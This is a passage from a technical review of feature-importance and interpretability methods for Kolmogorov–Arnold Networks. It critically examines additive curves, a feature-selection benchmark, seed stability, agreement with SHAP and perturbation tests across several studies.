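These shares are harder to interpret when features are correlated, because the parts vary together and their shares may not add up to 1. *InstaSHAP* (2025) considers an alternative that assigns each part its covariance with the output. An interaction can then get a negative share, even though adding it never worsens the best possible fit.

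### When a curve is the feature's effect

In a KAN with one layer, the output is just a sum of curves:

f(x) = ψ_1(x_1) + ψ_2(x_2) + … + ψ_n(x_n)

Moving x_j from a to b changes the prediction by ψ_j(b) − ψ_j(a), whatever values the other features have. The curve shows the feature's whole effect on this model's output, apart from a constant that could belong to any curve. Statisticians have long used models of this form, called generalized additive models. If the features are independent, the variance of each curve divided by the variance of the output is both the feature's main effect and its total effect.

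*CoxKAN* reports formulas of this kind for cancer survival. For stomach cancer, it lists terms such as 0.2·tanh(CALM2 − 0.4) and 0.8·arctan(0.4·C3 + 0.2), where CALM2 and C3 are the activity levels of two genes. The C3 term has the larger number in front but the smaller standard deviation, 0.08 compared with 0.15, so CALM2 matters more to the model's output. The sum predicts the logarithm of the hazard, the momentary risk of death, so the exponential of each term multiplies the hazard.

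*SurvKAN* (2026) makes time an input and drops the usual assumption that a feature multiplies the hazard by the same factor at all times. It says clinicians can use the learned one-variable functions to see how features affect risk over time. But if the log-hazard were a sum of one curve for time and one for each feature, each feature would still multiply the hazard by the same factor at all times. An effect that changes over time is an interaction between the feature and time, so you need a plot with both variables to see it.

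*GB–KAN* (Mohr and Frochte, 2026) combines boosting with small KANs and adds up each feature's curves over all the boosting rounds. It presents the resulting model as additive, with curves that sum to each prediction. But the paper's definition allows the hidden units to apply either the identity or ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The model is additive with the identity, as Cheon and colleagues also note, but generally not with ReLU. For example, suppose a unit computes ReLU(x_1 + x_2) and you draw each curve with the other feature at 0. At x_1 = 1 and x_2 = −1, the curves sum to 1, but the unit outputs 0.

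The reported accuracy suggests that at least some of the networks were not additive. On California housing, GB-KAN had an error of 0.49 (in units of $100,000), compared with about 0.55 for the purely additive spline model that Cheon and colleagues tested. The experiments used different procedures, so the comparison is not conclusive.

A curve can describe a model exactly and still be wrong about the world. In a credit dataset, Mohr and Frochte found that an external risk score of 20 to 30 strongly favored approval, while a score around 40 counted against it. They call the patterns plausible, but one would expect a rising risk score to push the decision in only one direction. An additive model makes this oddity easy to spot, but judging it still requires knowledge of credit.

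Additivity can also reduce accuracy. When Cheon and colleagues removed every interaction from their model, the error rose by 2.7% on abalone data but by 248% on airfoil noise data. *TabKAN* (2025) argues that even two-layer spline KANs are often not expressive enough for complex tasks, and stacks more layers. This moves the network further from a form in which each curve shows the effect of one feature.

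### Correlated features can trade curves

When features are correlated, even an additive model may not have a unique set of curves. If one feature's curve is close to a sum of curves of the others, part of its effect can move to them with almost no change in the predictions. Statisticians call this concurvity. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, illustrate it with simulated data in which the outcome is

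Y = 2X_1² + X_5³ + 2·sin(X_6) + noise

and X_5 is X_3² plus a little noise. A model can therefore replace X_5³ with X_3⁶. They trained additive models that use small neural networks for the curves. With X_1, X_5 and X_6 as inputs, the test error was 0.528, and with X_3 in place of X_5 it was 0.539. Each figure varied by about 0.01 between seeds, so accuracy gives little reason to prefer the correct set, although the two models give different accounts of what drives Y.

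A penalty can make the choice more consistent. *Curve Your Enthusiasm* (2023) penalizes correlation between the curves' outputs, and on this example its model kept the three features that directly affect Y, as did a model with an ordinary sparsity penalty. But Zhang and colleagues found that curves trained with the correlation penalty can still be nonlinearly related, so the penalty does not fully separate the features' effects.

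### Curves that feed another layer

In a network with a hidden layer, a first-layer curve shows only what enters a hidden unit. For example, Akazan and Mbingui used breast tumor data to plot the first-layer response for each of the three features that KAN-L2 ranked highest, and then the network's malignancy output as that feature alone varied. Two of the features count inward-curving ("concave") segments in the outlines of cell nuclei, and the third, radius error, measures how much the radius of the nuclei varies.

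| Feature | First-layer response | Malignancy output |
|---|---|---|
| Radius error | Roughly V-shaped | Rises, then levels off slightly |
| Mean concave points | Roughly V-shaped | Peaks in the middle, then drops sharply |
| Worst concave points | Falls throughout | Rises sharply, then levels off |

The first-layer plots alone are misleading for all three features. A falling outer function could explain the last two rows, since it turns a V into a peak and a falling curve into a rising one. It cannot explain radius error, where the first-layer curve is a V but the output rises steadily. The two arms of a V pass through the same heights, so any function of that curve alone would give the same output at two different values of the feature.

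Akazan and Mbingui suggest that the network combines the V-shaped curve with other directions in its hidden layer. Two units are enough to produce a straight line this way. If one receives |x| and the other |x| − x, subtracting the second from the first gives x.

Some papers nevertheless present the curves as directly readable. Yadav and Vijay (2026), in *Are Kolmogorov Arnold Networks (KANs) Suitable for Imbalanced Data Classification?*, describe each plotted curve as the model's "complete learned transformation for one input feature". Their benchmark networks have ten hidden units and two outputs, so each feature has ten inner curves, and each hidden unit feeds two outer functions. A single curve therefore shows the complete transformation on one edge, but only part of what the network does with the feature. They say an expert could see from one such curve that the model gives increasing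 weight to a protein measurement over its central range, but the outer functions could reverse or cancel that effect.

The plots are better evidence on Yadav and Vijay's main question of whether splines learn anything when the rare class has few examples. On one yeast dataset, an almost flat curve gained a clear shape after they added synthetic examples of that class. This shows that training changed the edge, regardless of how later layers use its output.

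They also average curves over random seeds and interpret a wide spread as unstable learning. But some of that spread may come only from how each network represents its function. If half the networks learn x in a hidden unit and the other half learn −x with a reversed outer function, the average curve is flat and the spread is wide, even though they all make the same predictions.

### Plotting the output instead

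The malignancy plots are more informative than the inner curves because they include the whole network. But Akazan and Mbingui varied each feature around a single reference input, and when features interact, the shape of the plot can depend on that input. For x_1·x_2, the plot for x_1 rises if the reference has x_2 = 1, falls if it has x_2 = −1, and is flat if it has x_2 = 0. With standardized features and an average reference input, both features would appear to have no effect. Drawing the plot for several reference inputs would reveal the interaction.

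The reference can also create impossible cases. Mean concave points is an average over the nuclei in an image, and worst concave points is the largest value among them. If you raise the average while holding the largest value fixed, the average eventually exceeds it. The sharp drop at the right of the plot for mean concave points may therefore describe images that cannot exist.

Decomposing a model's predictions into main effects and pairwise interactions gives plots that do not depend on one reference input. Cheon and colleagues did this for house prices in King County, Washington, where these terms reproduced 99.4% of the variance in their model's predictions. Increasing the above-ground living area from 1,500 to 4,000 square feet added $300,000 to the predicted price at latitude 47.70° N, but $268,000 at 47.35° N. The main effects alone gave a test error of $125,100. Adding the pairwise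 interactions reduced it to $104,100, close to the full model's $100,200.

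## The benchmark that tested the scores as feature selectors

In their benchmark, Akazan and Mbingui use each score to select a subset of the features, train other kinds of model on that subset alone, and measure how well those models predict. This tests whether the subset holds the right information, not whether the score describes the KAN. A score could describe the KAN correctly and still lead to a poor subset for a random forest.

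### Design

The benchmark has four classification datasets: wine samples (178 rows, 13 features), breast tumors (569 rows, 30 features), handwritten digits (64 pixels) and a synthetic set (500 rows, 10 features). The four regression datasets are California house prices (20,640 rows, 8 features), diabetes progression (442 rows, 10 features), diamond prices (53,940 rows, 10 features) and another synthetic set (500 rows, 10 features).

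Akazan and Mbingui compared KAN-L1, KAN-L2, KAN-SI and KAN-KO with four classical selectors:

- Mutual information measures how much each feature by itself tells you about the outcome.
- LASSO is a linear model with a penalty that pushes weak coefficients to zero.
- Permutation importance comes from a random forest.
- SVM-RFE trains a support vector machine, drops the features with the smallest weights, and repeats.

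Each selector kept 20%, 40% or 60% of the features. Akazan and Mbingui trained a random forest, gradient-boosted trees, XGBoost (a popular version of boosted trees) and a linear model on the features it kept. The linear model was logistic regression for classification tasks and, for regression tasks, ridge regression, which penalizes squared coefficients. They averaged the results over five folds (five splits of the data into training and test rows).

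The benchmark uses R² for regression, which is the share of the outcome's variance that a model explains. For classification it uses macro F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms in each class and averages the results over the classes. Both equal 1 for perfect predictions.

### Results with 60% of the features

The last column gives the best result among the four classical selectors.

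| Dataset and model | All features | KAN-L1 | KAN-L2 | KAN-SI | KAN-KO | Best classical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, ridge | 0.604 | 0.307 | 0.393 | 0.585 | 0.589 | 0.595 |
| California, random forest | 0.810 | 0.827 | 0.823 | 0.818 | 0.812 | 0.826 |
| Diabetes, random forest | 0.427 | 0.260 | 0.402 | 0.409 | 0.403 | 0.419 |
| Diamonds, XGBoost | 0.982 | 0.981 | 0.982 | 0.982 | 0.982 | 0.981 |
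| Synthetic regression, ridge | 0.99999 | 0.9885 | 0.99999 | 0.99999 | 0.9885 | 0.99999 |
| Synthetic regression, random forest | 0.882 | 0.892 | 0.898 | 0.898 | 0.892 | 0.897 |
| Breast tumors, boosted trees | 0.962 | 0.960 | 0.960 | 0.962 | 0.970 | 0.962 |
| Digits, random forest | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.996 |
| Synthetic classification, random forest | 0.900 | 0.906 | 0.914 | 0.906 | 0.914 | 0.910 |

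Akazan and Mbingui conclude that KAN-L2, KAN-SI and KAN-KO are competitive with the classical selectors and sometimes better, and that no selector is always best. This fairly summarizes most of the table. Most entries in a row are close together, though, and the few large gaps are more informative about the scores.

The clearest failure was on the diabetes data, where KAN-L1 lowered the R² of all four models by 0.14 to 0.19. No other selector lowered any model's R² by more than 0.04. Every selector kept the same share of the features, here six out of ten, so KAN-L1 did worse because it chose the wrong six. Akazan and Mbingui blame "overly aggressive pruning", but KAN-L1 pruned no more features than the others.

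### The missing income

In the California data, ridge regression fell from 0.604 to 0.307 with KAN-L1's features and to 0.393 with KAN-L2's. A straight line fitted to the district's median income alone explains about 47% of the variance in house values, so a ridge model with income among its features should do at least about that well. Both coefficient norms therefore almost certainly dropped income, the best single predictor, in at least some of the folds.

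This doesn't show up in the random forest's results. With KAN-L1's features, the forest scored 0.827, better than with all eight. Two of the other features are latitude and longitude, and a forest can presumably learn from them which neighborhoods are expensive, but a linear model can't. If the subsets had been tested only with random forests, KAN-L1 would have ranked first on this dataset.

The KAN itself probably used income rather than ignoring it and relying on location. The subsets selected with KAN-SI and KAN-KO gave ridge scores of 0.585 and 0.589, which are hard to reach without income. Akazan and Mbingui point out that all the scores can share one trained network. If they did here, the network's predictions depended on income, and the coefficient norms ranked it too low.

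The paper's discussion nevertheless recommends both KAN-L2 and KAN-SI for data like California's, where it says they follow tree models and ridge "with minimal loss". But KAN-L2 with ridge lost a third of the explained variance.

### A lost signal in the easiest dataset

The synthetic regression data should be the easiest case. The outcome is a weighted sum of some of the features, with almost no noise, so ridge regression can predict it almost perfectly if it has the right ones. Ridge regression reached an R² of 0.99999 with the six features chosen by KAN-L2, KAN-SI or any classical selector, but 0.9885 with those chosen by KAN-L1 or KAN-KO. KAN-L1 and KAN-KO have identical results for all four models, so they probably kept the same six features.

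The only plausible explanation for ridge's drop from 0.99999 to 0.9885 is that KAN-L1 and KAN-KO left out a feature that carries signal, although Akazan and Mbingui treat the differences on this dataset as tiny. Assuming the features are independent, the missing one accounts for about 1.1% of the outcome's variance if it was left out in every fold, and nearly 6% if it was left out in only one. The other selectors fit all the relevant features into six places, so KAN-L1 and KAN-KO must have ranked at least one irrelevant feature above a relevant one.

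KAN-SI should do well here. In a linear function each slope is constant, so KAN-SI ranks independent features exactly by the variance they contribute. KAN-KO may have failed because it counts offsets in the curves as importance. If the outer functions are nearly linear, a constant offset of about a tenth of the outcome's standard deviation is enough to rank an irrelevant feature above one that contributes 1.1% of the variance. KAN-L1 and KAN-L2 also count offsets, but KAN-L2 kept the right features, so offsets may not be the whole explanation.

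The mistake is again not visible in the random forest's score. The forest scored 0.892 on the selected features, which lacked a relevant one, and 0.882 on all ten, because removing irrelevant features helped more than losing a weak relevant one hurt. A selector can therefore improve on the full feature set without ranking the features correctly.

### How small a gap can mean anything

Akazan and Mbingui report no significance tests for these comparisons. On the breast tumor data, KAN-KO raised the F1 of boosted trees from 0.962 to 0.970, a net gain of about four correct predictions among 569 tumors. Even if the two models differed on only those four tumors, four flips of a fair coin would all land the same way one time in eight. On the wine data, the random forest classified about three more wines correctly with KAN-KO's features than with KAN-L1's.

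The noise in the regression scores can be seen indirectly. Ridge regression involves no randomness, so two selectors whose ridge scores match to four decimals very likely chose the same features. On the California data, LASSO and SVM-RFE match, and so do KAN-SI and mutual information. Yet XGBoost's R² differs by 0.0023 within the first pair and by 0.0014 within the second, presumably because its training depends slightly on chance or on the order of the columns. On the diamonds data, the gaps between selectors are smaller than that for all three tree models. KAN-L2, KAN-SI and KAN-KO have identical scores there on every model, so they probably all kept the same features.

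If KAN-SI chose the same features as mutual information on the California data, the KAN added nothing to the selection. Training a KAN also takes much longer. On the diamonds data it took 528 seconds, compared with 2.3 for mutual information and 0.3 for LASSO. Akazan and Mbingui reply that one trained KAN can be used for several scores and other analyses, which is a good argument for someone who wants the KAN anyway.

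The digits results need even more caution. Akazan and Mbingui list 11,797 images, but the scikit-learn library's standard set has 1,797. Every F1 score they report for this dataset at 60% is within 0.0001 of a multiple of 1/537, and 537 is the number of images in the standard set that show a 0, 1 or 2, so they probably used only those three digits. Many different sets of pixels are enough to tell three digits apart, which would explain why logistic regression reached a perfect score and why many selectors still gave 95% to 98% accuracy with only a tenth of the pixels.

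Keeping very few features is a harder test, because fewer of them can substitute for a feature that was left out. Akazan and Mbingui ran this test on two datasets. With a tenth of the pixels, KAN-L2's average accuracy on digits fell to about 83%, far below most of the other selectors. With a tenth of the breast tumor features, which means three, KAN-KO was noticeably unstable. Once selectors kept 30% to 40% of the features, nearly all of them did equally well on both datasets. The benchmark does not include a random selector, so it does not show how much of that success came from the ranking.

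### Stability and redundancy

Akazan and Mbingui also checked whether each score picks the same features in different folds. They kept the top 40% and measured the Jaccard overlap of each pair of folds, the share of all listed features that both lists contain. On diamonds the overlap was about 1 for every selector. On digits, where each list has 25 pixels, it varied:

| Selector | Average overlap on digits | Roughly how many of the 25 pixels two folds share |
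|---|---|---|
| LASSO | 0.86 | 23 |
| KAN-L1 | 0.85 | 23 |
| KAN-SI | 0.72 | 21 |
| KAN-L2 | 0.62 | 19 |
| KAN-KO | 0.49 | 16 |
| Random forest permutation | 0.45 | 16 |
| Choosing at random | 0.24 | 10 |

All four KAN scores are well above chance, but some of the agreement is expected because any two training sets in five-fold cross-validation share three quarters of their rows. KAN-KO's lower figure is less of a concern because neighboring pixels can replace each other, so a selector that switches between them may lose no accuracy.

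KAN-L1 was the most stable KAN score on digits, but it gave the worst feature selections on diabetes and, for ridge regression, on California.

To measure redundancy, Akazan and Mbingui compared the average absolute correlation among the selected features with the average among all features. They claim in their abstract that KAN selectors avoid "unnecessary correlation inflation". On diamonds, this is true of three of the four selectors. The average among all features was 0.267, which fell to 0.054 with KAN-L2 and to between 0.054 and 0.097 with KAN-L1 and KAN-KO, but rose to 0.328 with KAN-SI. On digits, the average among all pixels was 0.124, which rose to between 0.166 and 0.195 with KAN-KO and KAN-SI and to 0.229 with KAN-L2. The claim that KAN-L2 consistently gives the least redundant subsets is therefore wrong for digits, where its average correlation was 85% higher than the full set's.

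A rise in average correlation doesn't necessarily mean that a selector chose badly. Suppose four relevant features have correlations of 0.5 with each other, and six noise features are uncorrelated with everything. The average correlation between pairs of the ten features is 0.07. A perfect selector keeps the four relevant features and raises the average to 0.5, while one that keeps four noise features lowers it to zero. Something similar may have happened with digits, since pixels near the edge of the image are mostly blank and a good selector drops them.

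### Interactions remain untested

Akazan and Mbingui say that KAN scores can pick up nonlinear and multivariate relevance, where multivariate means that features matter only in combination. Their benchmark offers little evidence either way, because the synthetic regression has no interactions and nobody knows which features interact in the real datasets, or how strongly.

The synthetic classification data come closest to showing that the KAN scores detect interactions. At 60%, averaged over the four models, the KAN scores reached an F1 of about 0.89, against 0.88 for mutual information and 0.87 for LASSO. Mutual information scores one feature at a time and LASSO is linear, so interactions would give the KAN scores an advantage over both. But a curved effect of a single feature would also put LASSO at a disadvantage, and the gap to mutual information is only about four rows out of 500. Permutation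 importance from a random forest did as well as the KAN scores.

Akazan and Mbingui write that on synthetic data all the KAN variants "recover ground-truth features". Their evidence is the accuracy of models trained on the selected features, which can be misleading, as the synthetic regression shows. To support the claim, they would need to count how many of the planted features each score found.

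### Tests with planted features

*DualFlexKAN* (2026) includes a test of this kind on a modified KAN that learns an attention weight for each input. It uses a standard formula by the statistician Jerome Friedman, in which ten inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 but only five matter:

y = 10·sin(πx_1x_2) + 20(x_3 − ½)² + 10x_4 + 5x_5 + noise

The attention weights were highest for x_1, x_2 and x_3 and lowest for most of the irrelevant inputs. But x_7, which is pure noise, had a slightly higher weight than x_4. *DualFlexKAN* describes this as a slight overlap caused by chance correlations in a finite sample.

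The error is more serious than that. Leaving out the noise term, you can calculate each input's total effect from the formula, and the average absolute slope on which a perfectly trained KAN would base its KAN-SI score:

| | x_1 | x_2 | x_3 | x_4 | x_5 | x_6 to x_10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total effect | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Average absolute slope | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 0 |

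x_4 has the largest total effect of all ten inputs, and the attention weights ranked it below noise. Chance is a poor excuse with the 5,000 rows listed for this dataset. An irrelevant input would typically have a correlation of about 0.014 with the outcome, while the correlation for x_4 is nearly 0.6. More likely, the size of an attention weight simply does not measure how much the input matters, perhaps because later functions can make up for a small weight.

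The four KAN scores were not tested here, but the formula would suit such a test because it has an interaction, a curve, a strong and a weak linear effect, and five irrelevant inputs. The second row of the table also shows that finding the relevant features is easier than ranking them. A perfect KAN-SI would separate all five relevant features from the irrelevant ones, but it would score x_3 as high as x_4, which contributes almost four times as much variance.

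The planted tests in *KAN 2.0* and by Fan and colleagues don't fill the gap, because *KAN 2.0* used the attribution score and Fan and colleagues ranked hidden units.

Applied studies often use a weaker check: whether the ranking looks right to an expert. *Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks as Implicit Regularizers* (2026) classifies objects in the sky from their brightness in five color bands and their redshift, and ranks these features by the size of their first-layer edge outputs. The ultraviolet band came first, at 0.72, which the paper calls expected because that band is sensitive to a star's temperature and to quasars. Redshift came fourth, at 0.30, but an astronomer might just as well have expected it to come first, since it is close to zero for stars in our galaxy and large for most quasars. Agreement with expectations is weak evidence for a ranking when several others would also have seemed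 reasonable.

In their work on Alzheimer's scans, Murthy and colleagues compared the highlighted brain regions with the medical literature. They also used insertion and deletion tests, which add or remove the highest-scoring parts of an image and track how the prediction changes. Those tests can show that the network relies on a region, but not that the region matters for the disease.

### Counting false discoveries

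Research on other models shows what results a stricter test would give. *Consistent feature selection for neural networks via Adaptive Group Lasso* (2020) used a rule much like KAN-L2 on ordinary networks with ten hidden nodes, dropping a feature if the norm of its weights fell below 0.001. During training, a penalty called the group lasso pushed each feature's weights toward zero together. When the simulated outcomes contained noise, this method failed to remove the irrelevant features. Adding a second round of training, which penalized a feature more heavily if its norm had been small in the first, worked best. KAN-L2 uses the norms from ordinary training, without the group lasso or the second round.

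Statisticians usually report power and the false discovery rate for a planted test. Power is the share of relevant features that the method finds, and the false discovery rate is the average share of its selections that are irrelevant. A selector that always keeps 60% of the features cannot control the false discovery rate. If only three of ten features matter, it keeps six, so at least half of its selections are irrelevant however good the score is.

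Knockoffs offer a way to control false discoveries. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature that keeps its correlations with the other features but adds no information about the outcome. The researcher trains a model on the features and their knockoffs together, and selects a feature only if it scores clearly higher than its own knockoff. *GRIP2* (2026) explains that this limits false discoveries for any importance measure that changes sign when a feature and its knockoff trade places. The difference between the KAN scores of a feature and its knockoff would qualify, as long as training treats the two columns alike. Even a representation-dependent score such as KAN-L1 could then be used safely, because a poor score would find fewer relevant features but would not select more irrelevant ones.

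*SelectPFN* (2026) shows how demanding such a test can be. In its simulations with 20 relevant features and a target false discovery rate of 10%, the paper's own method found 47% of the relevant features and a LASSO-based score found 33%. With only five to eight relevant features, every method found almost none, because at that target the rule selects either at least ten features or none. Most of the datasets in Akazan and Mbingui's benchmark are too small for this. A knockoff test of the KAN scores would need a larger planted dataset, with well over ten relevant features, or a looser target.

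## Whether the scores repeat across runs and agree with other explanations

When nobody knows how relevant the features really are, researchers have to check a ranking indirectly. They can retrain the network with another random seed, compare the ranking with one from a different method, or remove the top features and see how much the predictions change.

### Different seeds

A KAN's random seed sets its starting curves and the order of its training data. Jaraiz, Gutierrez and colleagues (2026), in *Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction*, trained KANs with 468 seeds to predict the air pressure at points around a wing section. Some seeds gave very large validation errors, while an ordinary neural network was fairly steady across roughly 300 seeds. The KANs were also sensitive to settings such as layer size and learning rate, and only 312 of 2,472 random combinations converged.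 These KANs used Chebyshev polynomials instead of splines, so spline KANs may fail at different rates.

Jaraiz and colleagues measured prediction error, not feature importance, but a ranking from one of their bad runs would describe a network that had not learned the task. Such runs are easy to catch from the validation error. Networks that all fit well but rely on different features are harder to deal with.

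*KAN 2.0* trains a network to compute relativistic mass, m = m_0/√(1 − v²/c²), where m_0 is the object's rest mass, v its speed and c the speed of light. The network also received two extra inputs that physicists often use, β = v/c and γ = 1/√(1 − β²), so it only had to learn m_0·γ. With one seed, it used just m_0 and γ and had a loss of about 0.000001, while with another it also used β and had a loss of about 0.0001. At low speeds γ is close to 1 + β²/2, so a function of β can partly replace γ.

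A ranking from the first run would give β a score of zero and one from the second would list it as relevant, though each would be accurate for its own network. Physically, β is redundant rather than irrelevant, since you can calculate γ from β, or leave β out if you have γ.

The lower loss identifies the simpler network here only because the data have no noise. If the measurements of m had a noise variance of 0.01, the two test losses would be about 0.010001 and 0.0101, and it would take about 1,600 test rows for the gap to reach twice its standard error. *KAN 2.0* describes variation between seeds as "either a feature or a bug", because a second-best solution can still be interesting, and suggests using hypothesis tests to eliminate unwanted solutions.

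Mysore (2026), in *Temporal Functional Circuits*, measured directly how well feature scores repeat. The test used an artificial time series in which each value depends on the values 3 and 12 steps earlier:

x(t) = 0.6·x(t − 3) + 0.25·x(t − 12) + noise

The features are the past values, and a gradient-based score measures how strongly the KAN's first-layer edges respond to each one. Scores from different seeds correlated at 0.94 to 0.97, but they were only moderately good at finding the two lags that mattered. The KAN scores reached 0.44 and Integrated Gradients reached 0.53, on a scale where random guessing gets about 0.07 and 1 means that the true lags rank above all others.

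These scores were much more repeatable than accurate. The model's design may be part of the reason, since it adds a KAN correction to a linear forecast. This series is linear, so the linear part could capture much of the real dependence and leave little for the KAN edges. A correlation between raw scores also depends mainly on the few largest scores, so it can hide changes in how the rest are ranked. That makes it hard to compare with the rank correlations between seeds in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis*, which were even higher for a random forest (0.990) than for the neural network.

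A test of how the random seed affects rankings has to keep the data fixed. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 models and checked which pairs of features changed places in their SHAP rankings. When each seed also had a new data split, 37% of the pairs were unstable, but with fixed training and test sets the share fell to 23%. The fold-to-fold overlaps that Akazan and Mbingui report mix the effects of seed and data, since every fold changes the training rows. Fan and colleagues found that even in an unchanged network, the ranking of hidden units can change with the input range used to score them.

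Instability may also come from a step after training. In *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) trained KANs on ten physics formulas with three seeds each, then replaced every remaining learned curve with a standard function such as a sine. The usual method picks the function that best fits each curve on its own. On one formula, this method's test errors averaged 1,310 with a standard deviation of 2,210, so one run must have had an error of about 3,900 and the other two far smaller ones.

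Sovrano and colleagues then tried choosing each function by its effect on the error of the whole network. Applied to the same kind of trained KAN, this method gave an average error of 0.74 with a standard deviation of 0.39. Most of the instability on this formula therefore came from the replacement step. Feature rankings should be based on the trained curves, not on the formula extracted from them, because extraction can add its own errors.

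### Agreement with SHAP

SHAP scores a feature by how much the expected prediction changes when the feature's value becomes known, averaged over every order in which the features could be revealed. Each feature gets one value per prediction, and its importance is the average of the absolute values over the dataset.

De Luca and colleagues compared SHAP with the first-layer coefficients of their KAN for predicting California house prices. Both methods ranked median income and latitude in the top two of the eight features and population last, but ordered the other five differently. De Luca and colleagues explain that the coefficients measure how strongly the first layer encodes a feature, while SHAP measures the feature's effect on the final prediction. This fits the earlier examples in which rescaling a hidden unit changed the coefficients but not the predictions.

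The agreement is unlikely to be luck. Two random rankings of eight features would share their top two and last place only once in 168 times. But income is such a strong predictor of house prices that most reasonable methods should find it.

Even so, coefficient size does not reliably identify income as important. In Akazan and Mbingui's benchmark, both coefficient norms almost certainly dropped income from the same dataset in at least some folds. The two studies used different kinds of KAN, so De Luca and colleagues' good result may be specific to their network.

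Agreement between two methods is weak evidence that either is right about the data, because both describe the same network. In the earlier example with two copies of one feature, if the network computes 2x_1, then KAN-SI, KAN-KO and the usual form of SHAP all give x_1 the whole score. If training with another seed leads to 2x_2, all three give x_2 the whole score, even though the two features are identical in the data.

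Two methods can also agree because they share a source of error. De Luca and colleagues used KernelSHAP, which usually fills in unknown features with values from other rows. In the California housing data, this can combine the latitude of Los Angeles with the longitude of San Francisco, a point in the Pacific Ocean. Permutation importance creates the same kind of impossible location when it shuffles latitude. If the two methods agree about latitude, they may both be measuring how the network extrapolates to such locations.

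Two methods can also disagree when both are correct. For x_1 + 0.1·sin(50x_2), the example with a small ripple, SHAP gives x_1 about 80% of the importance because it measures how far each term moves the prediction from its average. KAN-SI gives x_1 only 24% because it measures how steep the function is.

Comparing two importance methods requires applying them to the same network. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Spatially Independent Multispectral Land Classification* plots SHAP values for a random forest and an ordinary neural network next to a KAN's own scores. If the charts differ, the cause could be the model or the method. SHAP works on any model, so running it on the KAN as well would separate these two causes.

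### Removing the top features

Perturbation tests compare a ranking with the network's behavior instead of with another ranking. Murthy and colleagues used them on their KANs for Alzheimer's scans. Their method scores each edge function, then carries those scores along every path from the image to the diagnosis. This produces one importance map for the whole group of patients, whereas most methods produce one per scan. They report competitive or improved results on insertion, deletion and sufficiency tests, using 7,428 scans. The insertion and deletion tests measure the area under the curve of the predicted probability as regions are restored or removed. A good ranking gives a large area for insertion and a small one for deletion. The sufficiency test keeps only the highest-scoring regions and checks whether the prediction still holds.

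These tests can expose real errors, such as a high score for a region whose paths through the network cancel.

All three tests assume that removing a region has a neutral effect on the network's prediction. Fluid appears dark on one common type of MRI scan, and Alzheimer's disease enlarges the fluid-filled spaces in the brain. Blacking out healthy tissue could therefore resemble this enlargement and raise the predicted probability of Alzheimer's.

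The tests can also contradict each other when regions carry the same information. Suppose regions 1 and 2 are mirror images, and either one is enough to add 0.6 to the predicted probability. Region 3 adds another 0.4. The table gives the areas for three possible rankings, scaled so that a constant probability of 1 has an area of 1:

| Ranking | Insertion area (higher is better) | Deletion area (lower is better) |
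|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 2 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.57 | 0.63 |

The first ranking is the best under insertion and the worst under deletion. Restoring region 1 early improves the insertion result because that region adds the most by itself, while removing region 3 first improves the deletion result because region 2 can replace region 1. A researcher who reports only one of the two areas therefore partly determines which ranking looks best.

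To test individual edges in a KAN that forecasts weather, Mysore ranked the first-layer edges by range, the difference between the highest and lowest values of an edge's curve on its grid, and set the top 50 to zero. The mean squared error rose by only 0.15%, but the layer has about 84,000 edges, and setting 50 random edges to zero had no measurable effect. The top-ranked edges also mattered more than random ones on three other datasets.

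The range doesn't depend on the data or the later layers. Mysore compared it with a score that depends on both, the average absolute product of an edge's output and the gradient of the forecast. Surprisingly, deleting the edges ranked highest by range had an effect 20 times as large as deleting those ranked highest by the second score. This may be because the second score adds up gradients over all forecast times before taking the absolute value, so an edge that raises the forecast for one hour and lowers it for another can score close to zero.

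The range still depends on how the network represents the function, but the result shows that training this network produced large curves on edges that mattered. Such scores depend on this kind of regularity.

Mysore also removed only the spline from each of the top 20 edges, keeping the base branch. On the weather data, this raised the error by 41% as much as deleting the whole edges did. The other 59% of the increase appeared only when the base branch was also removed, and coefficient norms don't include that branch.

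### Rankings in scientific work

The knot-theory result is still one of the best-checked KAN rankings. The KAN of Liu, Wang and colleagues picked out the same three invariants as DeepMind's attribution methods, but the researchers already knew DeepMind's answer, so this was not a blind test. They also refitted with only those three inputs and lost little accuracy, which is better evidence. This check does not depend on how the first network represented its curves, although other sets of three inputs might have done nearly as well.

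The strongest support came from a theorem proved by researchers working with DeepMind. It relates the signature to the slope of a knot, which is calculated from those three invariants. Researchers can rarely expect a proof in other applications, but they could do the same kind of refit in most of them.

Fronzi and colleagues used KAN attribution scores to study materials that turn heat into electricity. Each of their 15,000 materials had 128 features, and they kept the top two for each target. These were features 39 and 68 for the band gap, which strongly affects how well a material conducts, and features 39 and 83 for the Seebeck coefficient, the voltage produced per degree of temperature difference. When they then pruned weak edges, R² changed by no more than 0.02.

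This pruning test shows that the weak edges were unnecessary, but not that the top two features carry most of the information, because the pruned network could still use many other features. Training a KAN on features 39 and 68 alone would test whether they do.

Fronzi and colleagues also argue that plots of the chosen features agree with known physics, such as a higher Seebeck coefficient when a smaller band gap coincides with more charge carriers. But the 128 features are outputs of another neural network, which encodes crystal structures as lists of numbers, rather than physical measurements. Feature 39 has no agreed physical meaning, so its rank is hard to check against what we expect of band gaps and charge carriers. If someone retrained the encoder with a different seed, feature 39 could represent something else, and the ranking would then fail to repeat even if the KAN itself were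 stable.

Murthy and colleagues highlight named brain regions, including parts of the corpus callosum, the caudate nuclei, the medial prefrontal cortex and structures in the temporal lobe, and report that these match the medical literature. But Alzheimer's disease affects much of the brain, so many other lists would also find support there. It would help to know how often a random list of the same number of regions matches equally well. Comparing maps across their three datasets would be a stricter check, because a region that ranks high in all three is less likely to be an artifact of one scanner or one group of patients.

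### Pruning a small language model

The largest test of KAN scores in these studies is on edges inside a language model. *Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks for Small Language Models* ranks every edge function in the feed-forward layers by activity, which it calculates from the curves without running any text through the model. Removing the least active 20% to 25% raised the validation loss by less than 0.005. A rise of 0.005 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability about 0.5% lower, in relative terms.

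The ranking clearly carries information. The loss was 0.355 after removing the least active half of the edges and 1.87 after removing a random half. Even removing a random 10% raised the loss more than removing the least active 30%.

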